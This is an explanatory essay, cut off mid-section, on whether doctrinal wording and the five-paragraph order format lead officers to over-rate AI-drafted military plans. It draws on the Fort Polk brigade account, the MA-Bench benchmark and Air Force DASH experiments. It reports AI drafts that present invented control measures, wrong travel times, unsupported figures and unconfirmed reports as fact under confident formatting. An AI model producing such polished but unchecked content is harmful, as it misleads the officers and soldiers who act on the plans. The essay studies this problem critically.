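# Doctrinal wording and standard order formats as signs of competence in machine-drafted military documents

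## Orders, staff estimates and the language they are written in

Armed forces write their plans and orders in a prescribed vocabulary and under prescribed headings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce documents that follow both. An officer may rate such a plan as more competent than its content deserves because it uses the right terms in the right places. Whether officers do this depends partly on what staffs write, how they lay it out and what wording their profession expects.

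### What a staff produces

A staff is the group of officers, non-commissioned officers and soldiers who help a commander run a unit. Each section covers a field, such as intelligence, operations or logistics. According to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2015), which the Army has since largely replaced, the people in a command post keep estimates up to date, develop and distribute orders, coordinate with higher, lower and adjacent units, and support the commander's decisions. Planning follows a set sequence, which the Army printed on the cover of an older manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, analyses and compares them, obtains approval for one and writes the order.

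An operations order is a directive that tells subordinate units what to do, why, when and with what support. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Combat Orders Foundations*, a handout for new officers, distinguishes an order from a command in that an order leaves the subordinate some discretion over how to carry it out. A staff estimate is a section's continuing assessment of how its field affects the mission and the options. The Army calls it a running estimate because the section is supposed to keep revising it. Mission analysis is the planning step in which the staff states the problem, tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before it proposes solutions. *The Warfighter Handbook* (2025), an Army guide for leaders of small units, tells the leader to list both specified tasks, which higher headquarters has stated, and implied tasks, which are unstated but necessary to accomplish the others. A writer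 can copy the specified tasks from the higher headquarters' order but has to infer the implied ones.

Doctrine is the official guidance that armed forces publish on how to plan and fight, mostly in manuals. It fixes the meaning of terms and supplies the templates for orders and estimates. Some administrative documents use its formats too. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 5600.20S*, a directive on writing and maintaining publications, has paragraphs headed "Mission" and "Execution", with a commander's intent and a concept of operations underneath. Doctrine still leaves room for choice. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), its main manual on operations, General James McConville asked for leaders who "apply doctrine with judgment", and the 2015 staff manual allows commanders to modify its templates to suit the mission.

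### The five paragraphs of an order

An operations order has five paragraphs in a fixed sequence. *The Five Paragraph Field Order* (Smith, 1988), a monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, sets out what belongs in each, as does *OPORD*, an undated lesson plan for future commanders of military intelligence companies.

1. *Situation.* The writer gives the enemy's location, strength, activities and capabilities. For friendly forces, the writer copies the mission statements of the higher and neighbouring units word for word and adds the higher commander's intent. The paragraph ends with the units that join or leave the force for this operation.
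2. *Mission.* One statement covers who, what, when, where and why. It has to contain both a task and a purpose.
3. *Execution.* This is the longest part. It opens with the commander's intent, which describes why the operation is to occur and what success looks like. A concept of the operation then explains how the fight will run from start to finish, including movement and supporting fire. Tasks for each subordinate unit come next, and after them the coordinating instructions, which apply to two or more units.
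4. *Sustainment*, which older texts call service support. The writer plans supply, transport, medical care and the handling of prisoners.
5. *Command and signal.* The writer states where the commander and the command posts will be, who takes over if the commander falls, and which signals and radio arrangements apply.

Larger headquarters add annexes to this structure, each with its own format. The 2015 staff manual gives annotated examples of the annex formats from A to Z.

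The headings work as a checklist. If a writer forgets to plan the evacuation of casualties, which the lesson plan describes as often overlooked, the gap should show in paragraph four. But an entry can be under the right heading and still be wrong, for example if it says "One enemy company holds the bridge" when the company left yesterday.

### The layout of a staff estimate

Staff estimates vary more in layout than orders do. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) lists the doctrinal contents of an estimate as facts, assumptions, friendly and enemy status, civil considerations, conclusions, recommendations and risk, and notes that many staffs add forces available, tasks and shortfalls. Some staff sections use a five-paragraph template like an order's, and others use a "quad chart", a single page divided into four boxes.

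An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) blames these templates for a weakness in human staff work. Units commonly fill the boxes with facts, assumptions and constraints and leave conclusions and recommendations to the end, and staff members then fail to concentrate on reaching clear ones. A commander needs a conclusion, such as that fuel will run out on the second day and the attack should therefore pause at the river. A section can complete three boxes of the chart without drawing any such conclusion, so a template could be full without being useful even before machines began filling them in.

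### Where the order format came from

The usual account traces the five paragraphs to Captain Eben Swift of the US cavalry, and the documents support it. Swift gave the lecture *Field orders, messages, and reports* to officers at the Infantry and Cavalry School at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, on 22 November 1895, and it was published in 1897. Smith reproduces a sample brigade order by Swift in five numbered paragraphs, headed Fort Leavenworth and dated the evening before the lecture. Tactical Notebook's *The Paradox of the Five Paragraph Order* adds that Swift took the sequence from field orders in a book on wargaming by Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian staff officer. Smith and Tactical Notebook name different journals for the 1897 article but agree on the year and the German model. The War Department adopted the format in its regulations in 1906. Swift's paragraphs were close to the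 modern list and covered the enemy and the general situation, the writer's own plan, the tasks of the troops, the baggage trains and the position of the commander.

In a rival story, an instructor at Fort Benning invented the operations order in 1957 or 1958, but the five-paragraph format is about sixty years older. The War Department's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) already had sections on the composition of orders, checklists for field orders and standard forms, and Smith prints five-paragraph battalion attack orders from the Second World War. Battalions in that war used separate formats for attack, for defence and for situations still developing. By Vietnam, the Army had replaced these with a single format under the headings situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. An instructor in the 1950s may have contributed to that consolidation.

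The history also shows that much of the format is convention. Smith objects that the enemy situation comes first, while the commander's intent, the most important information, sits in a subparagraph of paragraph three. The only reason Smith could find is that the nineteenth-century German format began that way. By 1908, the Prussians' own regulations forbade any fixed scheme for orders to units in contact with the enemy. Some American units in Vietnam found five paragraphs cumbersome and used three, with the mission at the top. A writer who gets the sequence right shows knowledge of the convention, which has some value but is a different skill from planning an attack.

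### What doctrine asks of an order's style

Officers learn rules of wording along with the headings. In Smith's account of 1980s doctrine, an order should be clear, complete and authoritatively worded, and the writer should avoid "indecisive, vague, and ambiguous language" because it leads to uncertainty. Earlier manuals had warned against phrases such as "try to hold" and "as far as possible". Under the lesson plan, students should be "authoritative, direct, and simple" and avoid instructions that depend on an "if". The Marine Corps handout calls for orders that are "brief, clear, and definite".

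These rules exist because the soldiers who receive an order are probably tired and hungry. The lesson plan warns that an order that can be misunderstood will be. Swift's orders already left out conjectures, expectations and reasons for the measures taken.

The Army now keeps its formats for orders and estimates in FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which replaced the matching parts of the older staff manual. The style rules above come from doctrine of 1988 and earlier and from classroom material, so they document a long-standing convention, but FM 5-0 may word it differently.

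The convention matters for machine drafting because it gives the writer of an order almost no way to signal doubt. In most kinds of writing, people can do this with a hedge such as "we should get there by seven". Under the lesson plan, students list assumptions only in an operation plan, which is a plan for a contingency, and leave them out of the order. An officer who has calculated an arrival time and an officer who has guessed it will both write "not later than 0715". Confident wording in an order is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the content. An estimate gives its writer more room to express doubt because it has named places for assumptions and risk.

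Doctrine has been less consistent about technical language. Swift wanted orders "in plain phrase and short sentence", and the manuals of the Second World War and Vietnam told writers to drop technical expressions wherever they might be misunderstood. By 1988, doctrine advised writers to use accepted military terminology for clarity. Both rules are meant to produce orders that subordinates can read in only one way, and accepted terms help when readers know the definitions. *The Warfighter Handbook* defines three verbs that a civilian might use interchangeably. To *seize* an area is to take possession of it with overwhelming force. To *occupy* it is to move in and control it without enemy opposition, so a planner who uses this verb is telling the unit not to expect a fight. To *secure* it is to prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying it.

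### Register, format, jargon, fluency and tone

Doctrinal register is the vocabulary, phrasing and tone that military manuals prescribe and staffs use in official documents. It usually appears with four other features, and most research on how readers judge text has varied one of those four. The invented sentences below separate the features as far as possible.

| Feature | What it consists of | A sentence with this feature and without the others |
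|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal register | Prescribed military vocabulary, phrasing and tone | Second Platoon moving 0600 to bridge in order to protecting it, perhaps. |
| Order format | The fixed sequence of headings | Situation, not know; mission, maybe bridge; execution, somebody drive; sustainment, some food; command and signal, ask later. |
| Jargon | The technical vocabulary of any specialist community | Maybe torque converter solenoid it sticking. |
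| Grammatical fluency | Well-formed sentences that read easily | I am not sure, but we might reach the bridge before lunch if the traffic is light. |
| Confident tone | Assertion without hedges | No doubt at all, we is getting there early. |

The first sentence uses no technical terms. Its register comes from the pattern of a mission statement, which gives the unit, task, time and place, then the purpose after "in order to". Register can't be fully separated from confidence or jargon. The manuals prescribe a direct tone, so a document in full doctrinal register will normally sound confident. It will also contain jargon, including ordinary-looking verbs like "occupy" that have technical meanings. A finding about jargon or confidence in another field therefore applies only to that part of the military register.

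### One error in two wordings

Suppose that a unit has to drive 24 km at 12 km/h. The drive takes two hours, but the planner has allowed 75 minutes. In plain words the plan might read:

> We leave the assembly area at six in the morning and drive 24 km to the bridge at 12 km/h. We will be there by a quarter past seven and will guard it so that the brigade can cross.

As an order paragraph, with AA for assembly area and OBJ for objective, it might read:

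> 3. EXECUTION. a. Concept of the operation. Task Force 2-14 conducts a tactical road march from AA OAK along Route AMBER (24 km) at a march rate of 12 km/h, start point 0600, and occupies OBJ FALCON not later than 0715 in order to secure the bridge for the passage of 1st Brigade.

In both versions the unit will reach the bridge at 0800, 45 minutes late. At 0715 it will have covered 15 km, with 9 km to go. To arrive on time it would have to average 19.2 km/h.

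Form here means a document's wording and layout, and content means its facts, inferences, calculations and decisions. Apart from the invented names, the two versions differ only in form. The second passes every formal check, since it answers who, what, when, where and why, and uses "occupies" and "secure" as the handbook defines them, but none of these checks requires dividing 24 by 12. The question is whether officers who read the second version are more confident in the planner, and less inclined to do the division, than officers who read the first.

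In a full order, an officer could also miss the error because the three numbers are pages apart, whether the prose is professional or clumsy. The arrival time might be in paragraph two, the march rate in the coordinating instructions and the distance only on the map. A test of the effect of wording therefore has to keep the numbers equally easy to find in both versions.

### How widely the US military drafts with language models

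*Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and that officials were using AI to generate reports to Congress. On 31 August the department added a version of ChatGPT to the platform, alongside Google's Gemini. According to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026), staff may use it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. This permission does not cover classified orders.

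Machine drafting is available to most of the workforce, but its share of operational documents is unknown. At least one brigade has drafted its orders with AI. The figure of 1.5 million users is a poor guide to how many orders and estimates begin as machine drafts, because it includes people who use the platform for any purpose. Canter (2026), who has worked as an action officer, one of the staff who handle the Pentagon's daily business, gives a reason to think adoption may be limited. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter wrote in September that these officers still make charts, write papers and deliver briefings much as their predecessors did in 1956.

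### The argument in four premises

The claim that officers over-rate machine-drafted documents can be set out as four premises.

1. Language models reproduce the doctrinal register and the order format whatever the quality of the content.
2. The content often has faults that the form does not show, like the march time above.
3. Officers raise their estimate of a document's competence when its form is correct.
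4. Officers who know or suspect that a machine drafted the document do not lower that estimate enough to make up for it, although form that once took a writer some training to produce now costs almost nothing.

If all four hold, such documents read as more competent than they are.

The first two premises are about documents, and anyone can test them by reading what the models produce. If the second were false, and the content were usually as sound as the form, a high rating would be accurate. The third premise is that there is a form effect, meaning that wording and layout change a reader's rating while the content stays the same. Even careful officers could show this effect, because a reader with forty pages and an hour has to decide where to look, and correct form may influence that choice. The fourth premise can be true even if officers discount machine drafts heavily, as long as the discount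 is still too small. If they discount enough or too much, the fourth premise is false, and the conclusion fails even if the other three are true.

The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on planning in divisions, judges a plan by its content, specifically by whether it helps a unit act effectively when something unforeseen happens. An officer who reads a draft before the operation cannot observe that and has to judge from the text. No known experiment has given officers the same plan in doctrinal and in plain wording, so the case for the third premise has to rely on studies of other readers and a few observations of officers at work.

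## Correct form and missing content in machine-drafted plans

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, a US infantry unit trained to attack by helicopter, drafts its orders with AI. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described in 2026 how they used the tools during a field exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their account, written for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, bears on the first two premises: that models get the form right whatever the quality of the content, and that the content often has faults that the form does not show.

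### A spoken plan turned into an order

Twelve hours into planning a defensive operation, the brigade's lead plans officer spent 20 minutes talking through the terrain, routes, objectives and sequence of movements, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion as text, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operations order in the correct doctrinal format. The staff completed three brigade orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

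According to the captains, planners think aloud, in narrative and corrections, and a staff normally spends hours converting what they say into five paragraphs. The captains considered this conversion the most important use of AI in the exercise. The staff also had AI tools extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, draft timelines and suggest hard questions for a staff meeting. Over the whole planning cycle, the captains saw several kinds of error in the output:

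- wrong designations for units
- phase lines, which are lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement, in inverted order
- plausible names for control measures (the boundaries, routes and other graphics that regulate an operation) that did not exist in the original order
- travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, about as much as in the example of the 24 km march.

The tools gave no sign that anything was wrong. The section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credited training and the chiefs' refusal to treat AI output as validated. In an issued order, any of the errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a link-up.

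The captains do not say how many errors there were or how many drafts had them, and they could list only the errors that somebody noticed, so the error rate is unknown. They recommend wider use of the tools, and Lajeunesse is the brigade's innovation officer. Their report of errors is therefore more believable than their claim, made without figures, that AI extracted tasks more accurately than people did.

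The tactical idea in the transcribed order came from a human planner, so an officer who found the draft's scheme of manoeuvre sound would have been right to credit that person. The brigade deliberately kept AI out of developing courses of action, which the plans officer built by hand with the commander and the operations officer. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explained that language models are not good at this step because they do not really understand three-dimensional space.

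Another staff, with less time or confidence, may ask a model for the tactical idea as well. The resulting order would have the same headings and verbs, and a reader could not tell from the format whether an experienced planner had looked at the terrain. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that AI makes balanced plans so easy to produce that unresolved priorities can "hide behind competent structure". The writer reports seeing staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. This is one person's opinion and experience, but it describes the case in which correct form would mislead readers most.

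### Expert-looking documents with bad numbers

At Fort Polk, correct format and wrong facts occurred in the same drafts. A study of systems engineering allows a closer comparison because human experts had already written a version of each document. Systems engineers define what a complex product, such as a vehicle, has to do and how its parts fit together. Like staff officers, they work from templates with a prescribed vocabulary. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the documents for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University uses in teaching. They had three language models write the same passages from 52 prompts and compared the results with the experts' text using MAUVE, an algorithm that rates the similarity of two bodies of text from 0 to 1.

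The scores were close to 0 with general prompts and rose to between 0.91 and 0.99 when the prompts specified how long each answer should be. Specifying length hardly improves the engineering in a document, so these scores mostly reflect form.

The researchers then read the highest-scoring set of answers, which came from an early version of Claude. Claude set the acceptable price of one vehicle at $383 million, more than the price of an F-35 fighter, while the experts had set it at $0.60 million. Claude allowed $25 million for buying and running the whole fleet, compared with the experts' $3.5 billion, so a single vehicle would cost about fifteen times as much as the fleet. Both of Claude's answers had the expected layout, with a "threshold" and an "objective" figure and a note on which year's dollars they were in. Topcu and colleagues counted formatting among the models' strengths. They also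 identified three recurring failures, which were giving unsupported numbers, setting detailed requirements too early and adding specifications that nobody had asked for.

The models in this study are several generations old, and a current one would probably not price a small robot at $383 million. A more plausible price might make the missing calculation harder to notice. An engineer can see at a glance that $383 million is absurd, but could accept a price of $2 million in the same layout with just as little calculation behind it.

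Models can also learn military language specifically. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 107 million tokens (words or parts of words) of US doctrine and government publications, and then on questions and answers about defence. To teach it which answers to prefer, they had a second model write flawed ones, which had to be fluent but incomplete, too general, weakly supported or subtly confused about the subject. They kept about 19,000. This is fairly direct evidence for the first premise, since the second model wrote fluent answers about defence with deliberately poor content.

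The training did improve content. On a 100-point scale, the model's scores rose from 55 to 61 for correctness, from 48 to 60 for completeness, and from 70 to 78 for relevance to the question. The larger GPT-5 also scored highest on relevance and lowest on completeness. Relevance is only loosely related to form, and another language model did the scoring, so these figures are weak evidence of how officers would judge the answers. They do suggest that a model can stay on the subject more easily than it can cover it fully.

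### How MA-Bench grades a mission analysis

The most detailed evidence on the second premise comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models carry out a mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten imaginary crises set in real places. Each has a packet of ten to twelve documents like those a staff would receive, including the order from higher headquarters, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters. The packets include unconfirmed reports and contradictory figures, which a good brief has to take into account.

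Each of 20 models received the packets and instructions to write a brief of no more than 3,000 words, organized under twelve headings. Every model wrote at least three briefs per scenario.

The experts also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, between 74 and 170 for each scenario. Each covers a single point that a grader can check from the brief alone, and briefs get no credit for formatting, order or style. In the Gulf Guardian scenario, the United States has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, and the staff must also prepare for regime change in case the government orders it. One requirement is that the brief report the no-fly zone, which the packet states outright. A harder one is that the brief recognise the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change.

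Most of the requirements describe something that a brief should contain, and they have a weight of 9, 5 or 2 depending on their importance. The other 157 describe specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and a brief that makes one loses 5 or 9 points. The weighted score is

$$S = \frac{\text{weight of requirements met} - \text{weight of mistakes made}}{\text{total weight of all requirements to be met}}$$

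The example below uses the benchmark's weights with invented items about the seizure of a port.

| Item | Weight | Brief A | Brief B | Headings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire expires on day five | +9 | met | met | not met |
| Only one pier can unload fuel, so its loss would stop the advance | +5 | met | met | not met |
| The harbour pilots speak only Spanish | +2 | not met | met | not met |
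| An unconfirmed sighting of mines appears as a fact | −9 | avoided | made | avoided |
| Score | | 14/16 = 0.875 | (16 − 9)/16 = 0.44 | 0/16 = 0 |

Brief B covers more than Brief A, but one serious mistake halves its score. Twelve correct headings with nothing under them would score 0, as would several pages of good staff prose that met none of the requirements. A brief that met no requirement and also made that mistake would score −9/16, or −0.56.

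### What the briefs left out

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, counting both the requirements it met and the mistakes it avoided. Its weighted score was 0.574. The weakest model got 38% right.

Across the 16 main models, the briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that required inferring something no document stated. Every model showed this decline. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of model safety in military scenarios, similarly found that models identified facts in a scenario more reliably than they weighed them and decided what to do.

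Coverage varied in the same way across headings. The models met 72% of the requirements on constraints and restraints (what the force must and must not do), which they could largely carry over from the packet. They met 38% on decision points and areas to watch, and 31% on the information the commander needs before deciding. The plans described the present situation fairly well but covered the coming decisions thinly. Small Wars Journal found much the same weakness in human staff estimates, which had boxes full of facts but few conclusions.

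The researchers sorted the 31,882 unmet requirements by searching for keywords in the grader's explanations. About 60% were omitted entirely, 8% were covered incompletely, and fewer than 2% involved a false or unsupported statement. The method could not classify 28%. Only 2.5% of the failures came from putting content under the wrong heading, but the prompt had supplied the headings, so the test cannot show whether the models would have chosen the right ones.

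The large share of omissions comes partly from the method. These requirements specify what a brief must include, so a brief will usually fail one by omitting something. The grader does not have the packet and can detect a false statement only if an item covers it. If a model had given a battalion the wrong designation, as happened at Fort Polk, the grader would probably have missed it. The 60% figure shows that omissions are common, but not that they outnumber errors.

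The listed mistakes were also common. Each model averaged between three and five per brief, roughly half of them critical. Under the heading for known facts, the models made the listed mistake in 44% of the cases where it was possible, compared with 27% overall. A typical mistake there is presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. The layout itself could do harm here, because a reader will take anything under "Known facts" as established.

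### Why a gap is harder to see than a false sentence

Omissions in a machine-drafted plan are harder to notice than false statements, which a reader can check. An officer who looks for an invented phase line on the map will not find it. A wrong unit designation may not match the list of available forces, and an officer can recalculate a travel time. To notice an omission, an officer has to know beforehand what the document should contain, which means doing part of the mission analysis again.

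Headings help a reader find missing content only when a section is empty. If a brief lists five assumptions but the situation requires six, the assumptions section still looks complete.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe an example from one of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian. A table in the packet names seven governments that have offered to help, for instance with patrols or by taking in refugees. The model cited the relevant paragraph three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". The citations were correct, but a staff officer using the brief would not know which embassies to call. The word limit did not force this omission, since another brief by the same model named all seven.

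The same brief never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the commander's whole approach. The model listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for the release of evidence of the killings in another. Because the brief contained all the facts needed for the explanation, a reader might well make the connection without noticing that the model had not.

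The content filter on the model Claude Fable 5.1 stopped nine of its briefs in mid-sentence. Those briefs lost far more content than the one on Gulf Guardian, but any officer would see that they are unfinished.

The researchers argue that a reader judging the Gulf Guardian brief on fluency would find no fault with it. They did not test this. The planners in their study graded briefs with the requirements in front of them, so they already knew what to look for.

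Officers also have their own expectations of what a plan should contain. An artillery officer who reads a plan for an attack will look for the supporting fire and notice at once if there is none. Reviewers are more likely to miss smaller gaps, and the models left more of those. They met 57% of the critical requirements and 38% of those in the next category, which experts considered important. At Fort Polk, every error that the captains name is a false statement or a wrong number rather than an omission. The drafts may have had few gaps because the plans officer had talked through the whole operation, or the section chiefs, who were good at catching errors, may have missed the gaps.

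### How far to trust the benchmark

Nobody knows what a human staff would score on the benchmark, so a mark of 62% may not be poor. The benchmark contains no human-written briefs because, the researchers say, a planning team needs a week or more to write one. If human staffs scored 55% under the same limit, the best model would be the better planner. The second premise could still be true, because it only requires that the documents have faults that their form does not show. But an officer who rated such a brief above the average human one would be correct.

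The word limit explains some of the gaps. The researchers discarded everything after the first 3,000 words, which affected nearly half of the briefs by the 16 main models. When they removed the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.699, the highest of any model. The models could therefore make more of the required points with more room, but commanders need documents of a manageable length, and choosing what to include is part of staff work. Giving the models more computation for reasoning made little difference, shifting scores by at most 0.08.

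The language model GPT-5.6 graded the briefs. To check its grading, four qualified planners independently decided the same 190 items. Agreement among the planners was modest, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority of planners on 78% of the items that had a majority, which makes it roughly as reliable as a fifth planner. Two models from other companies also graded the briefs and ranked the models that wrote them in nearly the same order. Because experienced planners often disagree about whether a brief has made a particular point, a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

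Agreement was worst on the most serious mistakes, with a kappa of 0.21 between GPT-5.6 and the planners. The researchers attribute this to confusion over the wording, since a "pass" on these items means the mistake is present. They corrected thirteen items before the main grading. The count of three to five mistakes per brief is therefore less reliable than the pass rates.

*MA-Bench* has four authors, three of whom work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military. The systems engineering study also has one Scale AI employee among its authors. Scale AI might gain if buyers concluded that ordinary chatbots were not good enough for planning. The MA-Bench team has released its packets, requirements and graded briefs, so others can check the results or reuse the materials.

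### Plans as good as the officers' or better

An officer who rates a machine-drafted plan highly has made no mistake if the plan is good, however much its wording influenced the rating. The US Air Force has some evidence that machine-drafted plans can be good. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH, in which companies' AI tools and human operators worked on the same problems, such as how to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

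In the second experiment, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the project said that some of the machine plans would not have worked. He described the errors as subtle, comparable to choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* is more favourable and reports that the software was about as accurate as the people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right, since human planners make mistakes too.

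The machines did better in the third experiment. Writing for an Air Force public affairs office, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations (output that a model has made up).

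Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and deliberately put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written guidance in advance. In the project's scheme, producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund thought none of the tools was ready for operational use. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other teams' error rates or explains how the evaluators decided whether a plan was valid.

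The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage, but it is still evidence against any general claim that machine plans are full of hidden faults. An officer who rated every plan from the best tool highly would have been right 97 times out of 100. The experiment is weaker evidence about a chatbot that drafts an order from a pile of documents, because the tools in DASH were purpose-built and dealt with narrow problems, with about 20 pages of background material.

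*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) found that language models did nearly as well as officers at answering questions about battle scenarios. The researchers took ten scenarios from a wargaming company's website and removed all names, dates and places so that the models could not simply remember what had happened. Three models and six officers, from second lieutenants to colonels, then answered the same questions about causes, decisions and consequences. Annotators compared each answer with 30 facts per scenario, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it.

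The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a writer's statements that are correct) with recall (the share of the facts that the writer mentions). A captain had the highest score, 0.893. The two colonels averaged 0.879 and the junior officers 0.848. Claude 3.7 was the best model at 0.874, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 at 0.806. The officers were better at judging terrain, and Claude was better at tracing the knock-on effects of a decision. Claude needed about a minute per scenario, while the second lieutenants needed more than two and a half hours.

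This study has weaknesses too. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with six officers the small differences could be due to chance. They ran each model five times and scored only the fifth run. In one place they say they fixed this choice in advance, and in another they justify it by saying the fifth run had the most complete reasoning. Choosing a run for that reason would have favoured the models. They also call all ten scenarios historical, although one is a fictional 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The correct answers for that scenario must come from the wargame's own material.

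Even so, the models' answers were far more complete than the briefs in MA-Bench. Claude's precision of 0.92 and its F1 score together imply that it mentioned about 83% of the facts. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Doumanas and colleagues asked for an explanation of a battle, using a condensed scenario and six prompts that led the model through the analysis step by step. In MA-Bench, a model had one prompt and up to 243,000 characters of documents, and it had to select what belonged in the brief. The same model might therefore deserve a high rating for answering a staff's pointed questions about a small problem but leave large gaps in a complete mission analysis.

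## When correct form is evidence of competence

Few officers have time to redo the mission analysis behind a plan, so most have to judge it partly by its wording, its layout and what they know of its author. This is sensible if officers who write orders correctly also tend to plan well, because correct form is then evidence of a good plan. It leads to errors only if correct form stops being linked to good planning, which could happen if machines produce correct form for any content.

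### Expertise, trustworthiness and lack of time

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy a reader thinks an author is. In *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley distinguished expertise, the ability to make correct statements, from trustworthiness, the willingness to state what one believes to be correct. Two years earlier, Hovland and Walter Weiss had given students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students read that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written an article on atomic submarines, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, the credible sources changed more students' opinions at first, but this advantage had disappeared four weeks later.

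Those students knew who the supposed author was, but the reader of a staff document may know only which section produced it and then has to infer the author's expertise from the text. Correct form is some evidence of expertise but almost none of honesty. The inference is harder with a machine draft, because the officer who signs it may be an expert even if the program that wrote it did no planning.

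Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, explains when readers rely on cues of this kind. People who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, which is the central route to persuasion. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the author's reputation. Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 by telling students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. The strength of the arguments mattered most for students who would have to sit the exam, while for those who would have left by then, it mattered more whether the proposal came from a national commission or a high school class.

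In Shelly Chaiken's similar heuristic-systematic model, from 1980, readers apply simple rules, such as "experts are usually right", but can examine the content at the same time. Technical vocabulary and signs that the author belongs to the reader's profession could both create a good first impression, which may then influence how the reader interprets an ambiguous passage.

Officers have strong reasons to read a plan carefully, since lives may depend on it. But in both theories, motivation is not enough if the reader is short of time, tired or unfamiliar with the subject. Form should therefore influence a tired or rushed commander more than a rested one with time to read, and influence an artillery officer more in the paragraph on supply than in the one on supporting fire. Neither theory establishes whether relying on a cue is a mistake. That depends on cue validity, which is how well the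 cue separates good work from bad among the documents a reader meets.

### Why correct orders told readers something

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of costly signalling holds that something of no direct use to an employer can still reveal ability if able people can produce it more easily than others. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies the theory to job applications. Every worker could improve their chances by putting more effort into an application, but only the abler ones find the effort worthwhile, so employers can infer ability from the application.

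Orders fit this theory fairly well. Officers learn the format in training, so an author who gets the five paragraphs right has probably been taught some planning too. An untrained writer could copy the headings from a manual but would struggle to choose correctly between "seize", "secure" and "occupy".

Correct form was always a less reliable guide to differences among trained officers, because all of them can write the format but some plan much better than others. A hurried officer could also reuse last month's order and change the place names. So checking the form probably worked best for identifying authors who did not know the job at all.

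### The arithmetic of a broken cue

Suppose that half of all drafts are sound, meaning that an expert who checked everything would approve them. Suppose also that 90% of the sound drafts and 30% of the unsound ones have correct form. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for military documents. Out of 200 drafts, 90 sound and 30 unsound ones would have correct form. Correct form therefore raises the chance that a draft is sound from 50% to 75% (90 out of 120), which makes it useful evidence.

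Now suppose a language model writes the drafts and gives correct form to 95% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones. Of 100 sound and 100 unsound drafts, 95 of each look right, so a draft that looks right still has a 50% chance of being sound. A reader who keeps the old rule will put that chance at 75%, 25 points too high.

| Who wrote the drafts | Sound drafts that look right | Unsound drafts that look right | Chance that a draft that looks right is sound |
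|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90/120 = 75% |
| A model | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95/190 = 50% |
| Half people, half a model | 185 of 200 | 125 of 200 | 185/310 = 60% |

The general rule is

$$\text{odds after seeing the form} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{correct form} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{correct form} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

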